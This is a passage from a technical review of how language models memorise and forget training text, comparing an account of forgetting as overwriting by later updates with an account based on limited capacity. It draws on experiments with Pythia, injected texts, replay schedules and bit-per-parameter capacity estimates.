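Repeated text initially raised the log probability more than paraphrased text, but the two schedules ended at a similar level. Chang and colleagues conclude that models forget repeated text faster, and offer this as one reason removing duplicates from training data improves models. The evidence for faster forgetting seems weak. The difference in decay constants largely disappears with small batches, and at the latest checkpoint the decay constant for inferences is higher for paraphrased text (0.19) than for repeated text (0.16). Each schedule also used its own forty passages, so some of the difference may come from the passages.

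*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) reports an older result that appears to conflict with this. The paper defines an example as forgotten if, some number of steps after the model trained on it, a privacy attack can no longer detect or extract it at better than a chosen success rate. The researchers inserted strings of random tokens, called canaries, into the training of a language model with 110 million weights, in a single batch containing between 1 and 100 copies of each canary. The attack ranked the true canary among other possible strings by the model's loss. Its success score fell to the level of random guessing within 10,000 steps, and took longer to fall for canaries with more copies.

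The two findings are compatible because one concerns the share of the gain that is lost and the other the absolute level that remains. Suppose that many repetitions raise one text's log probability by 10 and a single exposure raises another's by 2. If the first text then loses 60 per cent of its gain and the second loses 40 per cent, the first has lost a larger share but keeps a gain of 4, while the second keeps 1.2. The remaining level is what matters to someone worried about leaked personal data.

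Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, studied repetition on a larger scale by training models from scratch on data with inserted book passages, biographies and test questions. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Using a one-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens, they tested whether the loss alone could distinguish inserted passages of obscure books from unseen ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.52 for passages inserted once, 0.55 for those inserted 16 times, 0.73 for 64 and 0.999 for 256. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), extraction of repeated book excerpts from ordinary left-to-right models grew with the logarithm of the number of repetitions and then leveled off.

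Training on varied wordings of a fact makes the fact easier to use but the original text harder to recover. Wei and colleagues trained additional models on paraphrased biographies. Given every detail about a person except one, and a list of candidates, their model with eight billion weights chose correctly 89 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent after training on exact copies. Given only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies. But models trained on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, answered the original questions no better than chance.

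### Spacing and order

The same study allows two tests of how the timing of a text's appearances affects memorisation. In the first, the researchers inserted the same texts into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. A text with 256 copies appeared about every 190 steps in the shorter run and every 930 steps in the longer one. Memorisation was weaker in the longer run on nearly all tasks, as expected if the model forgets more when exposures are further apart.

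The second test used six models of one billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens with the inserted texts confined to one half or one quarter of the run. The model that saw them only in the first quarter showed no memorisation of them at the end, although earlier checkpoints show that it had learned them. Confining the texts to the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them over the whole run, but the copies were also four times closer together, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of spacing. The learning rate also fell over the run, so the updates that followed late texts were smaller as well as fewer.

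Wei and colleagues' model lost the early texts, which is consistent with the threshold that Chang and colleagues estimated. For Chang and colleagues' one-billion-weight model at its middle checkpoint, the gain from repeated text should vanish after about 40 billion tokens, and Wei and colleagues' model trained for 75 billion tokens after its last exposure to the early texts. This result doesn't confirm a logarithmic law, because Wei and colleagues' tests could have missed the small remainder that a power law predicts.

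*Apertus* (2025) contains a hint of the opposite effect of order. It describes open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens that included inserted passages from old books. Among the 5 per cent of passages that the models memorised best, those from the first 9 trillion tokens seemed more strongly memorised than those from the next 3 trillion. This is weak evidence against Wei and colleagues, because the two groups contained different passages, which may have differed in complexity, and the strongest cases were works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, which also occurred elsewhere in the training data. The developers had also trained the models with a modified loss that skips some tokens to prevent recitation. This worked on the average passage, which the models could not reproduce even after 128 exposures. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025),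 by contrast, a model with 8 billion parameters and the standard loss reproduced most test passages almost completely after 128 exposures.

Because forgetting is fast at first and slower later, it makes sense to review new material soon and then at growing intervals. Experiments on replay, the practice of mixing old training text into later training, support this. In *FOREVER* (2026), growing intervals gave better results than equal or shrinking ones for the same amount of replayed text. In *When to Review* (2026), a spaced-repetition schedule like those people use for flashcards retained more old knowledge than uniform replay, by 23.8 percentage points in the small model TinyLlama but only 5.4 in a Llama model with three billion weights. Replaying the old examples with the highest current loss retained less, apparently because it neglected moderately difficult examples that the model was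 also forgetting.

### How a model first becomes able to learn facts

Chang and colleagues started from partly trained models, which could already absorb facts. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied how that ability arises in *How do language models learn facts?* They trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. Each model was trained on many wordings of a person's biography and tested on wordings it had not seen for that person. The researchers compared its loss with that of an ideal model that used only how common each birthplace or employer was and had no information about any individual.

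Learning went through three phases. The models quickly learned the overall frequencies and matched the ideal model. Their loss then plateaued for a time nearly proportional to the number of people. After the plateau, they learned who was born where. According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), the timing of this last phase depends on the test, because models come to recall facts and to recognise them at different points in training.

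Zucchet and colleagues traced the plateau to attention, the part of a model that moves information between token positions. They saved one model's attention patterns at various points in training and imposed them on a new model throughout its training. With patterns saved after the plateau, the new model learned without one. Patterns from very early in training made learning slower than untrained patterns did, because they directed attention to the type of attribute instead of the person's name. These results fit the way gradients travel through the model. When the model makes an error in predicting a birthplace, the gradient has to reach the positions that hold the name before the layers there can store the association. Until attention connects the two, most of the gradient goes to irrelevant words.

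Uneven exposure shortened the plateau. The researchers made each person's frequency fall with rank according to a power law. With an exponent of 0, everyone is equally common, and with an exponent of 1, the second person appears half as often as the first, and the third a third as often. The plateau was shortest at exponents between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the population size. Seeing a few people often apparently lets the model build its recall mechanism, which then works for everyone else. But once the plateau had ended, uneven exposure slowed learning about the people who appeared rarely. Training first on a subset of people and then on everyone avoided this tradeoff, and the models ended up knowing more than those trained on a fixed distribution. So how well a model learns a fact depends partly on how often it sees other facts of the same kind.

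### Damage to old facts from new ones

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model on biographies of new people, its knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing in biographies of the old people helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop. Further training on only a subset of the old people did not cause a similar collapse, so the extra training steps alone were not the cause.

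The attention patterns hardly changed, although the researchers had first suspected that new names disrupted them. They then reproduced the main features of the collapse in a toy network with one hidden layer and no attention. They conclude that the damage occurs mainly in the feed-forward layers, which act as associative memories, like the linear layer in which writing a second pair altered the first. The toy network makes this plausible but does not show that it happened in the language model.

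Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know tends to make it state more falsehoods. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) interprets these falsehoods as signs that the model has forgotten facts it once knew. The paper tests this by fine-tuning a model on a mixture of facts it already knows well and facts it doesn't know, then measuring its accuracy on other facts it knew well beforehand.

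Training on varied wordings of each new fact can reduce how much a model forgets of earlier ones. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught twenty invented facts to a Qwen3 model with four billion weights, one fact at a time. When they used one statement of each fact in two fixed formats, the final model correctly answered 1 per cent of questions about the first nineteen facts. When they used 24 varied examples of each fact, it correctly answered 46 per cent. With a second set of facts, the scores were 3 and 37 per cent.

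Researchers taught a model one fact and then ten others, varying the training text for each part separately, to find out whether the benefit came from the old facts or the new ones.

| Training text for the first fact | Accuracy after ten later facts with repeated statements | Accuracy after ten later facts with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

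The wording of the later facts affected how well the first fact survived, but the first fact's own wording made no clear difference. O'Neill and colleagues note that training on a repeated statement moved the weights further than the same number of steps on varied examples, so the size of the updates may account for some of the effect. Shrinking the repeated-statement updates to the size of the others would test this.

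### What the curves leave open

A forgetting curve shows the combined effect of all the updates since the last exposure. If a fact's log probability falls by 2 over 1,000 steps, every step may have lowered it by 0.002, or a few dozen batches on similar subjects may have caused nearly all of the drop. Some updates may even have raised it while others lowered it by more, and weight decay could have contributed a little at every step. Averaging over hundreds of test sentences, as Chang and colleagues did, smooths the curve and hides these differences further. O'Neill and colleagues' comparison shows that the choice of later texts matters, but not which updates on those texts caused the forgetting, or in which weights. Finding that out requires measuring the effect of individual updates on the fact.

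A low score does not show that a fact is gone. In O'Neill and colleagues' repeated-statement runs, the model answered every question about 54 facts incorrectly at the end, counting each of three runs separately. For these facts, the log probability of the original statement still kept a median of 69 per cent of its gain from training. More than two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact that the model had learned later. The model may therefore have stored the old fact but produced a newer one when asked. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, because they looked at one statement per fact and did not recover the correct answers from the model's internal states.

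Training also leaves traces that a recall test can't detect. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on six sets of data in succession. Its average internal states for the six sets lined up in the order of training, and the order remained detectable after thirty further passes through all the data mixed together. This shows that the model still represented the sets differently, but not that it retained the content of the early ones.

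Jagielski and colleagues showed that whether a model appears to have forgotten a training example can depend on how much the attacker knows. For a small image classifier, they gave the attacker the full training data and the exact order of the batches. The attacker could then repeat the training with and without the example and compare the resulting weights. This identified the correct version 97 per cent of the time, even after 95 further passes through the data, whereas an attacker without that knowledge became steadily less able to detect the example. A failed attack therefore can't prove that a model has forgotten something, and a successful attack that compares weights doesn't show that the model could still use what it learned.

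## The view that forgetting is overwriting by other updates

According to the overwriting account, a model forgets a text because its updates for other texts move the weights in a direction that raises its loss on that text. The memory then fades unless the model sees the text again. On this account, later updates that are roughly at right angles to the text's gradient leave the memory intact, however many there are.

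In a space with a billion dimensions, two random directions are almost exactly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.00003. An unrelated update therefore has little effect on how well the model remembers a text. Unrelated updates also help about as often as they hurt, so 10,000 of them typically add up to only about 100 times the effect of one. If every update hurts slightly, the total is 10,000 times the effect of one. Updates that each hurt slightly but consistently should therefore cause most of the forgetting.

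The account can also reproduce the forgetting curve that Chang and colleagues measured. Suppose a text's gain has three equal parts, which other updates erode exponentially with time constants of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps. The model then keeps 75 per cent of the gain after 100 steps, 42 per cent after 1,000 and 12 per cent after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in time removes about a third of the original gain, so the decline is close to logarithmic. However, no one has measured such rates, and other mechanisms could produce the same mixture.

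There is direct evidence that texts compete in this way. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, tracked the loss on individual tokens in models with 14 to 472 million weights. They measured how far the changes cancelled out:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta \ell_i\right|}{\sum_i \left|\Delta \ell_i\right|}$$

Here $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in the loss on token $i$. $D$ is 0 if all tokens improve together and 1 if the improvements and setbacks cancel completely. After roughly 5,000 steps, the overall loss abruptly began to fall more slowly, and $D$ rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. This means that setbacks on some tokens went from cancelling about a third of the improvement on others to cancelling about nine tenths. The gradients of different tokens also became more opposed. But the study covered all tokens, so it doesn't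 show whether this conflict specifically erases memorised texts.

Eichin and colleagues address that question in *Don't Forget!* (September 2026), the fullest statement of the overwriting account so far.

### An exact split of the loss change

The dot-product rule is approximate and assumes plain gradient steps. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLAIND*, derived a version that is exact for AdamW. The first step is to write the update at step $s$ as a sum of parts, which the optimiser subtracts from the weights:

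$$\theta_{s+1} = \theta_s - \Big(\sum_{z \in B_s} u_s^{z} + u_s^{\text{mom}} + u_s^{\text{wd}}\Big)$$

There is one part for each text $z$ in the batch $B_s$, one for momentum (the running average of earlier gradients) and one for weight decay. AdamW computes its new running average as $m_{s+1} = \beta_1 m_s + (1-\beta_1)\,c_s\sum_z g_z$, where $g_z$ is the gradient of text $z$, $\beta_1$ is the share of the old average that it keeps, and $c_s$ is a factor that shrinks unusually large gradients. AdamW then multiplies each entry of the average by that weight's own step size, $r_s = \alpha_s/(\sqrt{\hat v_{s+1}}+\epsilon)$. It also divides by $b_s = 1-\beta_1^{s+1}$, which corrects for the average having started at zero and soon becomes practically 1. The parts are therefore

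$$u_s^{z} = \frac{r_s}{b_s}\,(1-\beta_1)\,c_s\,g_z,\qquad
u_s^{\text{mom}} = \frac{r_s}{b_s}\,\beta_1 m_s,\qquad
u_s^{\text{wd}} = \lambda\,\alpha_s\,\theta_s$$

The second step is to follow the loss on a text $x$ along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. At each point on the line, the loss changes at a rate equal to the dot product of the gradient there and the total displacement. Adding up these changes gives

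$$\ell(\theta_{s+1};x)-\ell(\theta_s;x) = \Phi_s(x)\cdot(\theta_{s+1}-\theta_s),\qquad
\Phi_s(x)=\int_0^1 \nabla\ell\big(\theta_s+p(\theta_{s+1}-\theta_s);x\big)\,dp$$

$\Phi_s(x)$ is the average gradient of $x$ along the line. Using it instead of the gradient at the start removes the approximation error. For example, suppose a single weight with the loss $\theta^2/2$ moves from 1 to 0.5. The starting gradient of 1 predicts that the loss will change by −0.5, but the average gradient of 0.75 gives the true change, −0.375.

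Each part $u$ of the update therefore contributes $-\Phi_s(x)\cdot u$ to the change in loss, and the contributions add up to the whole change. Eichin and colleagues write each one as a product of three factors:

$$-\Phi_s(x)\cdot u = -\,\lVert\Phi_s(x)\rVert\;\lVert u\rVert\;\cos\big(\Phi_s(x),u\big)$$

The first factor is the text's sensitivity, or how much its loss changes when the weights move. The second is the size of that part of the update, and the third is how well it aligns with the text's gradient. Because a dot product is a sum over weights, the same split works for any layer.

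The researchers approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at 100 points. In *ExPLAIND*, this approximation reproduced every classification made by three small networks. For EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, the average error was less than 0.01% of the average loss change.

The parts of the split add up exactly, but they don't show what would have happened without a given text. Every text in the batch affects $\hat v$, so removing one would change the other parts too. *ExPLAIND* warns against reading the scores as causal. When the researchers retrained an image classifier on random halves of its data, the outputs predicted from the scores had a correlation of only 0.06 with the actual outputs, about the same as for two rival methods.

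### Repeated and rare texts in Pythia

Eichin and colleagues applied the method to six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each model they chose 128 sequences of 64 tokens, 32 in each of four groups. The groups differ in whether the final model can recite the second half of the sequence from the first, and in whether the second half occurs more than five times in the training data. The threshold of five comes from *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, which found that the model's confidence best distinguished memorised from unmemorised texts at six copies. Eichin and colleagues filtered out code, number sequences and repetitive passages.

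Pythia's checkpoints don't include the optimiser's running averages, and finding every place a text really appeared in the training data would have taken a lot of work. The researchers therefore simulated one update at each of 33 checkpoints. For the batch, they used 1,024 passages from the end of the training data plus the test texts. They set momentum to zero and estimated $\hat v$ from another 256 passages.

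The table gives the results for the model with one billion weights. Self alignment is the alignment of a text with the part of the update that comes from that text.

| Group | Copies in training data | Self alignment | Alignment with the other texts' updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised, repeated | More than 5 | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative from step 256, and increasingly so |
| Memorised, rare | Up to 5 | About 0.25 | Near zero |
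| Not memorised, repeated | More than 5 | About 0.18 | Near zero |
| Not memorised, rare | Up to 5 | About 0.18 | Near zero |

Weight decay also opposed the repeated memorised texts throughout training, but its alignment with the rare ones approached zero in the second half. Eichin and colleagues conclude that the rest of training keeps overwriting the repeated texts, so the model has to see them repeatedly. They think the model can keep a rare text after a few exposures because that memory lies at right angles to most other updates.

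The loss on the repeated memorised texts separated from the loss on the controls by step 256, and the loss on the rare memorised texts did so by step 1,000, both within the first 1 per cent of training. Most of the measurements had settled by about step 20,000, so later training seems mainly to maintain and refine existing memories.

Under plain gradient descent with a small step, self alignment would be 1 for every text. It falls below 1 because AdamW divides each weight's gradient by its recent size. If a text's gradient is (3, 1) and the recent sizes are 10 and 0.1, the rescaled gradient is (0.3, 10), and the cosine between the two is only 0.34. High self alignment therefore means that rescaling changed the direction of the text's gradient relatively little. That could help the model learn the text, but it doesn't show whether the model will retain it.

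### What the rare memorised texts are

The contrast between repeated and rare texts depends on counting exact copies, which may be the wrong measure. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* notes that many of the rare memorised texts are legal or liturgical, kinds of text one would expect to find often. It suggests that the model has memorised slight variations, such as different translations of the same prayer.

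Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, doubt that rare memorised texts are a separate category. They trained small image-recognition networks to sort texts by the attention patterns that Pythia produces while reciting them. With the existing categories, the networks did worst on the rare memorised texts, scoring 64.7 out of 100. With only three categories (texts the model recalls, texts it can largely guess from the opening, and texts it hasn't memorised), the lowest score for any category was 89.0. The researchers conclude that memorisation after a few exposures may be an illusion, which fits the results of Huang and colleagues' injection experiments.

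*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (November 2026) also reports a link between partial copies and memorisation. Memorised texts usually overlapped much more with the rest of the fine-tuning data than other texts the model had learned in a similar way. In one category of mathematical web pages, the median overlap in short word sequences was about 4,700 for memorised texts and 35 for the others. If the same holds in pretraining, the average alignment could be near zero because near copies reinforce the model's memory of a rare text while other texts weaken it.

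*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* provides some evidence against this explanation. Rare texts with more near matches in the training data were no more likely to be memorised, and sometimes less likely. Eichin and colleagues' method scores each passage in the batch separately, so they could have checked which passages helped and which harmed each memory, but they added the scores of all 1,024 together.

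### Predicting which texts a model will memorise

If alignment matters for memory, it should help predict which texts the final model can recite. Eichin and colleagues tested this on the 128 texts with a linear classifier, fitted to measurements from one checkpoint at a time and scored on held-out texts. At step 10,000 of the one-billion-weight model's training, the classifier was 84.4 per cent accurate using the loss alone, 75.0 per cent using sensitivity, update size and the alignments, and 90.6 per cent using all of these together. The combined classifier's accuracy peaked at 96.1 per cent by step 40,000.

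The improvement at step 10,000 is eight texts out of 128, so it could easily be smaller in a larger sample. The improvement was bigger in the model with 6.9 billion weights, where accuracy rose from 77.3 to 88.3 per cent, or by 14 texts. Loss is less informative for that model because large models also predict unmemorised text well.

The classifier results give mixed support to the explanation. When the classifier was not given the loss as an input, self alignment was the strongest positive sign of memorisation, and alignment with other texts was the strongest negative sign. When the loss was included, self alignment added little, and sensitivity was the most informative of the new measures early in training. The model could already recite many of the texts by step 10,000, so the classifier was partly detecting texts the model had already memorised.

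Half of the texts in the sample were memorised, which makes the task easier than it would be on real training data. If a model memorised 1 per cent of its data, which Dentan and colleagues cite as an upper figure, and the classifier were right 90.6 per cent of the time for both memorised and other texts, only about 9 per cent of the texts it flagged as memorised would actually be memorised.

### Lower layers and the removal of weights

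Memorised texts had the highest sensitivity and self alignment in the lower layers, those nearest the input. The opposition to repeated texts was also strongest there, in the first four layers. Among the layer types, self alignment was highest in the feed-forward layers, at about twice the level of the controls.

To test whether these weights matter for recitation, Eichin and colleagues ranked them by how much each had contributed to lowering the loss on the 64 memorised texts, and set the highest-ranked weights of the final model to zero. When the ranking used only checkpoints up to step 2,000, zeroing 2 in 10,000 of the internal weights removed nearly all recitation from the one-billion-weight model. When it also used later checkpoints, zeroing 2 in 100,000 was enough, which is at most 20,000 weights. These smaller interventions raised the loss on the control texts by less than 0.1.

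Removing a single attention head from the first layer of the same model left it able to recite only five repeated texts and one rare text. The loss on the controls rose by about 0.25, so the typical probability of a correct token fell by more than a fifth. The researchers found no such head in models with 1.4 billion weights or more.

These experiments show that recitation depends on the selected weights, but not that those weights store the individual texts. A single wrong token spoils a recitation, so a slight general loss of accuracy could also stop the model from reciting them. The researchers also used the same texts to choose the weights and to test the effect. If the intervention stopped the model from reciting other memorised texts too, it would have damaged a general ability to recite.

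Most of the weights were in attention layers, although self alignment was highest in the feed-forward layers. Dentan and colleagues found that attention in the lower layers mainly matters for texts that the model can guess from their openings, so the single head may contribute little when the model has to recall a text.

### Does opposition explain forgetting?

Training changes a model only through its updates, so if the loss on a text rises, some update must have opposed the text's gradient. That would also happen if the model had run out of capacity, or if the knowledge were still there but no longer reached the output, so finding such an update can't by itself confirm the overwriting account. It is more useful to know which updates oppose a text, in which layers, and whether the opposition predicts what the model will forget.

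It also doesn't explain why the updates conflict. Other passages might share a text's opening but continue differently, or they might use the same weights for something unrelated. Telling these two causes apart would require comparing individual texts, or even individual tokens.

Repetition may itself cause the opposition. If a text appears regularly and its loss has settled at a low level, each appearance lowers the loss, so the updates in between must raise it by the same amount. Any text that a model sees regularly and has learned well would therefore show opposition from the rest of the data, even if the model would have retained it with fewer copies. This does not apply to a rare text, which has no regular updates of its own for the others to offset.

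The repeated controls, whose alignment was near zero, count against this explanation only if they appeared about as often as the memorised texts. Texts were grouped only by whether they had more or fewer than six copies, so either set could have far more copies than the other. An injection experiment could settle this by showing the model many texts equally often, then stopping and checking whether it first forgets the texts that other updates opposed most.

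The rare controls can't settle the question because they came from the end of the training data. At most checkpoints, the model had probably not yet trained on them, so it had nothing to forget. A comparison with rare texts that the model could once recite and then forgot would be more informative. Eichin and colleagues grouped texts by what the final model could recite, so their groups don't isolate those texts.

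A simple version of the overwriting account also predicts that a model memorises texts seen late in training better than early ones, since fewer updates follow them. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the models, describes a test of this prediction. According to *Position* (2026), the first result was null. This is weak evidence against overwriting, because most memorised texts have copies throughout the training data. When Wei and colleagues controlled when every copy appeared, the model lost the early texts.

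### Errors the simulation could introduce

The simulation omits momentum, which is a serious gap. Pythia's optimiser gives the current batch a tenth of the weight in each new running average and gives earlier gradients the rest. The omitted part of the update would be about twice as large as the batch's part if successive gradients were unrelated, and nine times as large if they were identical. Averaging over several batches also reduces noise, so the simulation may well understate steady opposition from other updates.

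It also leaves out the nine tenths of a text's own update that momentum applies in the steps after its batch. Huang and colleagues found that a model could recite the most of a new text 25 to 100 steps after seeing it, and they suspect momentum is the reason. *ExPLAIND* reports that in EuroLLM, the effect of momentum switched between raising and lowering the loss from one measured step to the next, so it is hard to say how including momentum would have changed the result for Pythia.

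The estimate of $\hat v$ seems less of a problem on average. Eichin and colleagues calculate that it changes the updates by about 4 per cent, or up to 10 per cent if the gradients have many extreme values. But it may fail for rare words, because a token's input weights receive a gradient only when that token appears. If a token in a test text is missing from the 256 passages, the estimate for its input weights is zero, and dividing by it makes their update far too large. Real training avoids this because $\hat v$ includes the current batch.

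This error would inflate the updates for texts with unusual words and lower their self alignment, so part of the gap between memorised texts and controls could come from differences in vocabulary. The researchers did find that the largest updates were in the input weights, and that removing those weights harmed the controls as much as the memorised texts.

The evidence is also limited to exact wording, one family of models, and 32 texts per group. A fact learned from many differently worded passages might have a different pattern of support and opposition.

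### A theory of reinforcement and decay

A mathematical theory of when repetition outpaces forgetting would strengthen the account. Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, propose one in which each appearance of a pattern moves its strength toward a target and every step shrinks it by a fraction $d$. With a learning rate $\eta$ and a probability $p$ of appearing at each step, the average strength settles at this share of the target:

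$$\frac{(1-d)\,\eta\,p}{d+(1-d)\,\eta\,p}$$

Frequent patterns survive and rare ones fade, but the theory models uniform decay rather than conflict between texts. It also failed its own quantitative test on a small network. The frequency a pattern needed to survive rose with roughly the cube of the decay rate, not in proportion to it as the theory predicts. The decay in that test was at least 300 times as strong as in the earlier textbook example of weight decay. The theory therefore offers little support for overwriting in language models.

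### Whether larger models memorise faster

Eichin and colleagues agree with Tirumala and colleagues that larger models forget less, but the two groups disagree on whether larger models also memorise faster. Tirumala and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 13 billion weights and counted how many times each model had to see the training examples before its top prediction was correct for a given share of the tokens. On about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text, larger models needed fewer passes to reach 90 per cent, and this held when all the models used the same learning rate. On a much larger collection, where repeated passes were impractical, larger models needed fewer updates to reach lower thresholds.

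Correctly predicting a token is a loose definition of memorisation, especially on the larger collection, because better models also predict more tokens in text they have never seen. The result for 90 per cent is harder to explain by better general prediction, since ordinary prose isn't that predictable.

Eichin and colleagues found that the loss on memorised texts flattened at around step 5,000 in models of every size. But they selected the texts separately for each model, from those it could recite at the end of training. A large model's sample can include difficult texts that a small model would never have memorised, so similar timing doesn't mean that the two models learn the same text equally fast.

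Injection experiments avoid this problem by giving the same new texts to different models. Huang and colleagues found that a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights reproduced longer stretches word for word after 20 exposures than one with 160 million weights did after 40. Chang and colleagues found a larger gain per exposure in the larger of their two models. On this evidence, Tirumala and colleagues are probably right that larger models need fewer exposures to memorise a given text.

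A different method supports the claim that larger models also keep more of what they memorise. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) estimates how much training on a batch improved Pythia's later predictions of that batch, and reports stronger and more persistent effects in larger models. Eichin and colleagues attribute the persistence to weaker opposition from other updates, but larger models also have more room to store what they learn, which could also explain it.

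## The view that forgetting comes from a shortage of capacity

A model has a finite number of weights with finite precision, so it can hold only a finite amount of information. A billion 16-bit weights cannot record more than 16 billion bits, and in practice training seems to use only a fraction of that. On the capacity account, a model forgets because it has filled the usable room and must drop something old to take in something new. Let $C$ be the model's capacity, $I_{\text{old}}$ the information it already holds and $I_{\text{new}}$ the information it takes in. The information it loses is then at least

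$$I_{\text{lost}} \;\ge\; I_{\text{new}} - (C - I_{\text{old}})$$

The term in brackets is the model's unused capacity. A model with a capacity of 2 billion bits that already holds 1.9 billion and takes in another 0.3 billion must lose at least 0.2 billion. If it held only 1 billion at the start, capacity would not force it to lose anything.

According to the overwriting account, choosing better update directions could always spare an old memory. The capacity account holds that this becomes impossible once the model is full, so it predicts that a larger model trained on the same data will forget less, and that no training method can eliminate forgetting in a full model.

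### How much a model can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity with biographies of invented people. They drew each attribute at random from a list of known length, so they could calculate how much information the attribute carried. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities carries about 16 bits, and a birth city drawn from 200 carries about 7.6. A person's pronoun and attributes together carry about 48 bits. The researchers then used a trained model's accuracy to work out the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each lost none of this knowledge, while rounding them to 4 bits reduced the amount stored to 0.7 bits per parameter.

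In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random tokens instead, which leave a model nothing to learn except the sequences themselves. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that gives a sequence the probability $p$ can encode it in $-\log_2 p$ bits. If that code takes 200 bits, the model has stored the other 504. As the researchers added sequences, the total stored rose and then levelled off. The limit averaged 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.8 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added only 9 per cent.

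*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into the commonly quoted range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but estimates vary with the set-up. *Linger and Lose* (2026), using a method modelled on that of Morris and colleagues, reports 3.0 to 3.3 bits for models with 10 and 25 million parameters, but 2.5 to 2.7 for models with 50 million. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds only about 0.8 bits per parameter when small models memorise random labels.

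At 2 bits per parameter, a model with one billion parameters can store 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes, which is enough for the attributes of about 42 million of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 5.1 million random sequences, or 330 million tokens. Ordinary text takes less room because much of it is predictable. If each token still carries 3.6 bits (a loss of 2.5 nats) after the model has learned the general patterns of the language, the model could store a billion tokens word for word. A common rule for efficient training is to use about 20 tokens per parameter, or 20 billion tokens for this model, so it could store at most a twentieth of its training text.

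A model can train on much more text than it could ever store and still have unused capacity at the end, because filling that capacity takes many repetitions. In one of Morris and colleagues' runs with 4 million random sequences, the model trained on each sequence about 500 times and filled only about four fifths of its capacity. With 8 million sequences and about 250 repetitions of each, it filled just over half. Most passages in a pretraining corpus appear far less often than that.

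### What a model keeps when room is short

A model's estimated capacity does not determine which facts it will lose. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with "junk" text, with seven junk tokens for every useful one. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, the loss was only a factor of 1.3. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one. The token added no parameters, so the model already had room for most of the knowledge it had failed to store.

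Huang and colleagues, in their work on why larger models learn more, offer a theory of how training allocates the room. They analyse a simple network that learns a mixture of prediction tasks through a narrow internal layer of width $N$. Each task requires several features, and the strength of a feature is how much of the task's loss it removes. The utility of feature $j$ of task $k$ is

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

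where $\pi_k$ is the share of the training examples that belong to the task and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is the feature's strength. The best network of width $N$ keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility.

Suppose a common task makes up 95 per cent of the examples and a rare one 5 per cent, and that the features of each have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The common task's first five features then have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, while the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A network of width four learns only features of the common task. A network of width five also learns the rare task's best feature, which even a network of width one could have learned if trained on the rare task alone.

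The theory also describes how common tasks erase rare ones during training. Let $G_F$ be the combined gradient of the common tasks, $\mu_1$ the highest utility among their features, and $\delta_F$ the total utility of the common features that the network has not yet captured. Then

$$\lVert G_F \rVert \;\le\; 2\sqrt{\mu_1\,\delta_F}$$

Once the network has fitted the common tasks well, little of them is left to learn, so their gradient must be weak. In the example, widening the network from 4 to 16 and giving all the capacity to the common task reduces $\delta_F$ from 0.21 to 0.058, which roughly halves the limit on the gradient.

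This is only an upper limit, and the average gradient of the common tasks is zero at their own best solution, whatever the network's width. Width matters when a batch of rare examples moves the network away from that solution. If the rare feature has a lower utility than the common feature it displaces, training on the common tasks removes it again. A wide network already represents the common features with high utility, so a rare feature only has to displace those with almost none.

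Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then presenting many of its examples at once, so that its overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each burst but lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks retained enough for the next burst to add to.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by treating training as a knapsack problem, in which a model fills its limited capacity with whatever reduces the loss most. The best use of that capacity can change abruptly, so a model may learn almost nothing from a small collection of fact-rich text until the model's size, or the collection's share of the training data, passes a threshold. One proposed remedy is to discard part of the collection at random, so that the remaining facts appear more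 often and storing each one reduces the loss more.

### Tests in language models

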